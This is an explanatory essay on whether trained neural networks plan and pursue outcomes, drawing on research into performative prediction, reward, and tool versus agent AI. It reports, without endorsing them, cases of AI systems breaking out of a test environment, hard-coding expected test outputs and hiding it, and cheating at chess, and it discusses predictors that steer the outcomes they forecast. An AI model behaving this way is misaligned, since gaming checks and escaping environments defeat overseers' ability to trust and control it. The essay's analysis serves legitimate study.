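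The second remedy shows that such a network can compute the right first step, so the problem is what ordinary training rewards. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the same problem may limit planning in language models. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" during training, teacher forcing supplies the correct "an" and the model continues from there. A model that learns from the results of its own outputs has to continue from its mistakes, so it may be under more pressure to plan. The Sokoban networks learned this way, and when they pushed a box into a corner, they could not get it out.

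Later training may also build on planning that a network already does. Nainani and colleagues compared Gemma-2-2B before and after it was trained to follow instructions. On programming tasks that the later version solved, the earlier version also got the improvised parts right. It planned too, but did worse on the parts that needed planning.

### Could it all be correlation?

A sceptic could accept all of these results and still say that the networks have only learned which words and moves tend to go together. Carrots, hunger and rabbits often occur in the same texts, and a feature for "rabbit" might be active early in the poem for that reason alone. The model might then reach the word without having chosen the earlier words to lead to it.

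The sceptic may well be right about results that rest on probes alone. Ma and Rui point out that a rhyme could be readable at the line break because the model's attention brings it there, whether or not anything later uses it. Even a probe that finds a real plan can also pick up other things. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues found that probes also gave weight to channels that merely varied with the plan, and that changing the path channels directly steered the player's next move better than using the probes.

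The experiments that change a representation are harder to explain on this reading. Removing the feature for "accountant" makes the model less likely to write "an", which wouldn't happen if the feature were only a by-product. The sceptic can reply that the feature might raise the chance of both words directly, because they so often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by strengthening the feature while holding all the model's other features fixed. The effect on the article was much weaker, so most of the feature's effect normally passes through other features, including some that promote the article. The model also can't be treating the two words as one long word in every case, because "is 1" isn't a fixed expression, yet the model correctly wrote "is" before "1" in a problem about how many dogs were left.

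One weakness of such experiments is that they can force a network into states it would never reach by itself. Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma-3-27B normally uses the rhyme stored at the line break or responds to it only when someone replaces it. Setting a feature to zero is a milder intervention than adding activity from another run, and Hanna and Ameisen's result for "an" holds under it.

The sceptic's argument also depends heavily on the word "only". The father's knowledge that a new battery makes a car work is a learned regularity as well, and it becomes part of a plan when he uses it to choose what to do first. By that standard, a model that writes "an" because "accountant" is coming has one element of planning, but it lacks others. None of the experiments on language models shows a model comparing several continuations by where each would lead. Claude 3.5 Haiku had both "rabbit"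 and "habit" available, but that doesn't show that it weighed one against the other.

The Sokoban network has something like this comparison, since its routes compete and the blocked ones disappear. Bush and colleagues also tested it on levels where walls appeared and disappeared during play, which never happened in training, and found examples in which it still formed workable plans. A new wall across a route is much like the closed bridge on the commuter's way to work, and a network following a memorised route would have run into it.

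## Does a trained network aim at a future state of the world?

The Sokoban network picks moves because of where they lead, but it learned by pushing boxes and getting rewards for the results. Many networks learn from fixed examples instead, and their outputs during training have no effect on the world. Some of these networks still make predictions about the future, such as the chance of rain tomorrow. But an output about the future is not necessarily an action chosen for its result, because an output and the world can come to match in two ways.

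In her book *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a shopper with a list and a detective who follows him and writes down what is in his basket, as Thompson (1998) recounts in an encyclopedia article of the same title. If butter is on both lists but not in the basket, the shopper fetches some, while the detective crosses it off his list. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Propositional Attitudes* uses it to separate beliefs and expectations, which should fit the world, from desires and hopes, which the world should fit.

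A prediction works like the detective's list, because someone who predicted rain and sees sunshine has to correct the prediction, whereas a planner, like the shopper, changes the world to match the goal.

Ordinary supervised training treats a network's outputs the way the detective treats his list, as something to correct when it doesn't match. If a photograph has the label "cat" and the network's output is "dog", training changes the weights and leaves the label alone. Backpropagation computes how the loss depends on the output while treating the label as a constant, so it never adjusts the weights to make the label match the output. The weights are more like the shopper's basket, since the training program keeps changing them until the outputs match the labels. But this describes the training run, and it doesn't support the claim that the network's output is an action.

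### A forecast that changes the outcome

But labels sometimes depend on outputs. Suppose an app publishes a weekly forecast p of the probability that a town's petrol stations will run dry at the weekend. Drivers who see a high number fill up early, so the real probability of a shortage is 0.2 + 0.5p.

The app's programmers start with a forecast of 0 and regularly refit it to recent weekends. At first, shortages occur on 20 per cent of weekends, so they raise the forecast to 0.2. The higher forecast raises the share to 30 per cent, so they raise the forecast to 0.3, and the share goes up to 35 per cent. The forecast settles at 0.4, where it exactly matches the share of weekends with shortages.

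If a shortage counts as 1 and no shortage as 0, the expected squared error at this point is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. A forecaster that chose p for its effect would forecast 0. Shortages would then occur on 20 per cent of weekends, and the expected squared error would fall to 0.2 × 1² = 0.20. The forecast of 0 would be wrong, but it would score better because it makes the town easier to predict.

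Both forecasters have the same loss. For any p, the expected squared error is 0.2 + 0.1p, so it rises at a rate of 0.1 as the forecast rises. That rate has two parts:

- If the probability of a shortage stayed where it was, the error would change at a rate of p − 0.4.
- The forecast also changes the probability of a shortage, which adds 0.5 − p.

Ordinary training computes only the first part, because it treats every recorded outcome as fixed. It therefore stops at p = 0.4, where the first part is zero. If training also included the forecast's effect on the outcome, it would push p down to 0.

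In this example, the forecast with the better score also leads to fewer shortages, but that isn't always the case. If the drivers are slightly more nervous, so that the probability of a shortage is 0.2 + 0.6p, a forecast of 1 scores as well as a forecast of 0.

| Probability of a shortage | Forecast | How the forecaster arrives at it | Weekends with a shortage | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
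| 0.2 + 0.5p | 0.4 | Repeated fitting | 40% | 0.24 |
| 0.2 + 0.5p | 0 | Choosing it for its effect | 20% | 0.20 |
| 0.2 + 0.6p | 0.5 | Repeated fitting | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.2 + 0.6p | 0 | Choosing it for its effect | 20% | 0.20 |
| 0.2 + 0.6p | 1 | Choosing it for its effect | 80% | 0.20 |

### Learning and steering

Economists had already worried about such forecasts. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it was about. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied that a published forecast can still come true. Herbert Simon, later one of the creators of the General Problem Solver, separately made the same reply that year. They assumed only that the outcome depends continuously on the forecast.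 If we plot the outcome against the forecast, an unbroken curve from the left edge of the square to the right must cross the diagonal, where the two are equal. In the first petrol example, it crosses at 0.4.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*, their name for predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a bank that thinks a customer may default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that appear once people use it. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data its own use produces. In the petrol example, the forecast of 0.4 is stable and the forecast of 0 is optimal.

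Repeated retraining provably converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and curved enough and the predictions influence the data weakly enough. In the first petrol example, each refit halves the distance to 0.4. But suppose a road tends to jam when the forecast says it will be clear, so that if the forecast probability of a jam is p, the actual probability is 1 − p. Retraining then changes a forecast of 0.2 to 0.8 and back again, and never converges.

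Perdomo and colleagues also showed that stable and optimal models lie close together under similar conditions. When predictions have a stronger influence, a stable model may perform very poorly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which the methods that find stable models converge to the one with the highest loss of any model. The nervous drivers are another such case, because no forecast has a larger expected error than the stable forecast of 0.5.

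That forecast is still perfectly calibrated, since there are shortages on exactly half the weekends. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) extends this point to a much stricter kind of calibration. A predictor can meet this stricter standard on outcomes it shapes and still have the largest possible loss. So a forecaster with an excellent record may still be shaping events, and you can't tell from its record whether it chose its forecasts for that effect.

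Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conclude that a model can predict well by learning, which means fitting current conditions better, or by steering, which means moving conditions to where they are easier to predict. Lowering the petrol forecast from 0.4 to 0 worsens the fit to current conditions, and the error would rise from 0.24 to 0.40 if shortages stayed as common as before. But shortages become rarer, so the error falls to 0.20. Ordinary retraining would never make this change, because it only improves the fit to current conditions.

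Later research studies settings with several forecasters. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a case study of competing mortgage lenders and a proposal to score forecasters jointly, so that competition removes their reason to steer.

### Learners that shift their own inputs

Ordinary training ignores a forecast's effect on the outcome, but a seemingly harmless addition to the training method can change that. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with tasks small enough to make the result easy to interpret. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve a learner's score, and hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive weren't there.

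In the first task, a learner predicts two random numbers, both zero on average, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable on the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds a little over 0.25 to the expected squared error on the current step but removes a source of error on the next.

Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent did not use this opportunity. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the step size. The loss function stayed the same, but in large populations the learners often made the bad prediction that made the next step easier. Gradient descent did not reward them for that easier step, but the outer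 loop compared their resulting scores.

The second task is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always adds half a point to the present reward and subtracts one point from the next. A learner that always defects therefore gets −½ each time, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to maximize only the present reward, so the learners should have defected. Ordinary learners did, but many of those with an outer loop learned to cooperate.

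This happened even when the outer loop compared the learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time as well, so cooperators tend to have higher rewards at any given moment. The same correlation can distort the estimates of Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that estimates the value of each action. Without an outer loop, Q-learning kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three out of five runs. So we can't tell from the loss, or from how far ahead a learner is supposed to look, which effects its training will reward.

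Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender, in which showing readers an article always raises their interest in similar ones. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only once accuracy passed 60 per cent. The experiment shows that the choice of training method can increase the drift even when the measure of success stays the same. It doesn't show that real recommenders change people's tastes, because the researchers built the drift into the simulation.

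As a remedy, they rotated the learners through different copies of the environment, so that any learner's investment in the future benefited another learner. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to its normal level in the small tasks, though cooperation still occurred up to 20 per cent of the time in one setting. The rotation didn't work for the recommender.

The learner in the first task is only two adjustable numbers, with no input and no hidden layer, so it can't contain a prediction of what its output will do. The outer loop kept it because of what its output did, much as natural selection keeps a useful wing. Even when training rewards outputs for their effects, then, the trained system doesn't necessarily aim at those effects.

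| System | Do its outputs affect what happens next? | Does training credit them with the effect? | Does the system predict the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network that learns to label a fixed set of photographs | No | No | No effect to predict |
| The petrol forecast, refitted every week | Yes | No | No |
| The two-number learner with an outer loop | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Sokoban network | Yes | Yes | In part, through its routes |

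### What reward does

Reinforcement learning is designed to give a network credit for the effects of its actions, through a reward that depends on them. The simplest methods, called policy-gradient methods, have the network try actions and then make those that led to high rewards more likely. Suppose the petrol app varied its forecast a little from week to week and received the negative of the squared error as its reward. Lower forecasts would do better on average, so training would push the forecast towards 0 without anyone giving the app a model of the drivers. Perdomo and colleagues point out that any performative prediction problem can be recast as reinforcement learning.

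Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a network trained with reward usually does not aim at reward. He counts a system as aiming at reward, or as a "reward optimiser", if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that led to the reward, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because training strengthened computations about rubbish.

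Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by pointing out that it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with reward, like the colour red in the mazes where every door was red. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success but didn't produce animals that care about it above all else.

Theorems guarantee that some algorithms find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner thinks their conditions fail in practice. The theorems require thorough exploration, and a robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

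Part of this argument doesn't rely on analogy. In policy-gradient methods, the reward determines how training changes the weights, and the network needn't receive the reward as an input or represent it. Turner's account of which computations get strengthened is less certain. It relies partly on a comparison with a person who enjoys a pizza and becomes more likely to repeat the decisions that led to it, and he admits that changes to weights may not translate neatly into English. His point about evolution is stronger than it may seem, because he uses evolution as a counterexample to the general rule that selecting for something produces a system that pursues it. One counterexample is enough to refute that rule, no matter how little evolution resembles gradient descent.

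The argument also has limits, some of which Turner acknowledges. He restricted it to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the world, and he hadn't analysed language models that receive reinforcement learning after learning from text. That text probably includes a good deal about reward, so such a model may already contain computations about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the essayist Gwern disagreed with Turner, holding that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. AlphaZero is a plausible example, since its search compares moves by how likely they are to lead to a win, and its training rewards winning.

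A trained network may still have aims. The post *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes target states, which a system acts to bring about, from success metrics, which score its behaviour. Turner's robot might well have a clean room as a target state, even if its reward was only a success metric.

### Does success require pursuit?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training for success on hard tasks tends to produce systems that pursue outcomes. According to the book's *Resources for Chapter 3*, an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes. This definition is about behaviour and doesn't require human feelings. A commuter who keeps driving to a bridge after it has closed wouldn't meet it, because they are following a habit without adapting to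 the change.

In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue from what hard tasks require, using the example of an AI assigned to cure a disease. They allow that some simple drug discoveries might cure Alzheimer's, but they doubt that anything could cure ageing without persisting through setbacks, working out what it needs to know and running its own experiments. If training keeps whatever solves such problems, it will tend to keep these traits.

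Yudkowsky and Soares support this claim with an analogy to human evolution. People who actively sought hot meals and sharper axes left more descendants than people who sat idle, so humans ended up with many strong desires. Hardly any of these desires were for descendants, and people eventually invented birth control. Like Turner, Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a trained system to pursue exactly what its training rewarded. But they rely on the analogy more than he does, because they use evolution as evidence of what training will probably produce. It therefore matters whether gradient descent resembles evolution in the relevant ways. One difference is that humans had to survive for years in a varied world, while a network that labels photographs never has to overcome an obstacle.

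Their other evidence comes from AI systems. OpenAI's o1, which they say was trained on general puzzles and not on hacking, broke out of its test environment during a computer-security exercise to fix a broken test. *Aren't AIs just tools?* adds that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated on programming tasks by returning the values a test expected instead of solving the problem, and that users reported it hiding this. These cases don't depend on an analogy with evolution. The o1 case is stronger because the model overcame an obstacle that wasn't part of the exercise. Returning the expected values could just be a habit that training rewarded, as Turner's account would predict.

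The post *Chess bots do not have goals* objects that success in a narrow setting doesn't show that a system wants to succeed. A chess program makes excellent moves, but it doesn't bait weak opponents into mistakes or look for extra games to win. If its opponent makes an illegal move, it doesn't protest or respond with an illegal move. Many goals would produce the same play on the board but different behaviour elsewhere, and training on chess doesn't select among them.

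In *Sore loser*, Morris (2025) reports on a study in which researchers had language models play chess against Stockfish. Some of the models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, cheated by getting help from Stockfish itself. An ordinary chess program couldn't do this, because it can only output moves. The cheating suggests that the aim of winning guided more than these models' choice of moves, though we can't tell from it whether they would have cared about winning if they hadn't been asked to play.

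In *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a network trained only to predict would probably come to steer eventually. One reason they give is that predicting a complicated world requires a network to direct its own attention to the relevant parts of the problem. That is plausible, but steering attention inside a network is different from steering events outside it. Their second reason is that the best way to predict something is often to make it come true, as a scientist does by designing an experiment. But as the petrol example shows, ordinary fitting never rewards a network for making its forecast come true or making the town easier to predict, even though either would improve its score. A network trained on old text has even less opportunity to steer, because someone wrote the next word before the network predicted it. Steering would have to come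 from an additional training method that rewards it, or from aims that arise in the network for some other reason.

### From answering to acting

Even if a network only answers questions, its users may have reasons to let it act, as Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI, in Holden Karnofsky's sense, works out which action would score best and shows it to a person, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent AI carries the action out. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to look more like Google Maps, since programmers can usually separate calculating the best action from carrying it out.

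Gwern's first reply is economic. People want to reach a destination, and directions are only a means of getting there. Human approval also takes time. If it accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the speed of the whole process. He notes that YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning.

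His second reply is that acting also makes a system better at finding answers. A system that can choose its own data can pick the examples it would learn most from. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which led it to positions that had never come up in human games. Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always limit itself to answering questions. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

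The word "want" in Gwern's title is a figure of speech, since the pressure he describes acts on the companies and armies that decide what to build. His argument therefore doesn't depend on networks resembling planners. He supports it with economics, the logic of choosing data, and cases such as AlphaGo and YouTube, and a critic can dispute each of these separately. Gwern himself links to a 2019 report in which Eric Drexler argues that narrow tools will win out economically despite the benefits of agency.

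Some of Gwern's examples are weaker because he uses "action" so broadly that it includes a network's selection of which parts of its input to attend to. By that standard, every transformer acts, even one that only predicts the next word of an old book, and the claim that better networks act more becomes almost as uninformative as the claim that they all compute mappings.

A related post, *Tools want to become agents*, describes a more direct route. Suppose someone asks a powerful tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources at hand. The tool is itself one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. The tool can arrive at this plan without any desire to act, as long as its model of the world includes the tool itself.

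Gwern also doubts a firm boundary between answering and acting. Drivers follow directions from Google Maps, so its answers already change the traffic, and sometimes make it worse. Suppose a navigation service trains a network only to predict travel times from past journeys. Its forecasts would affect traffic, but its training would ignore that effect, as with the petrol app. If engineers instead rewarded the network based on how long drivers' journeys actually took, its training would begin to account for the traffic it causes.
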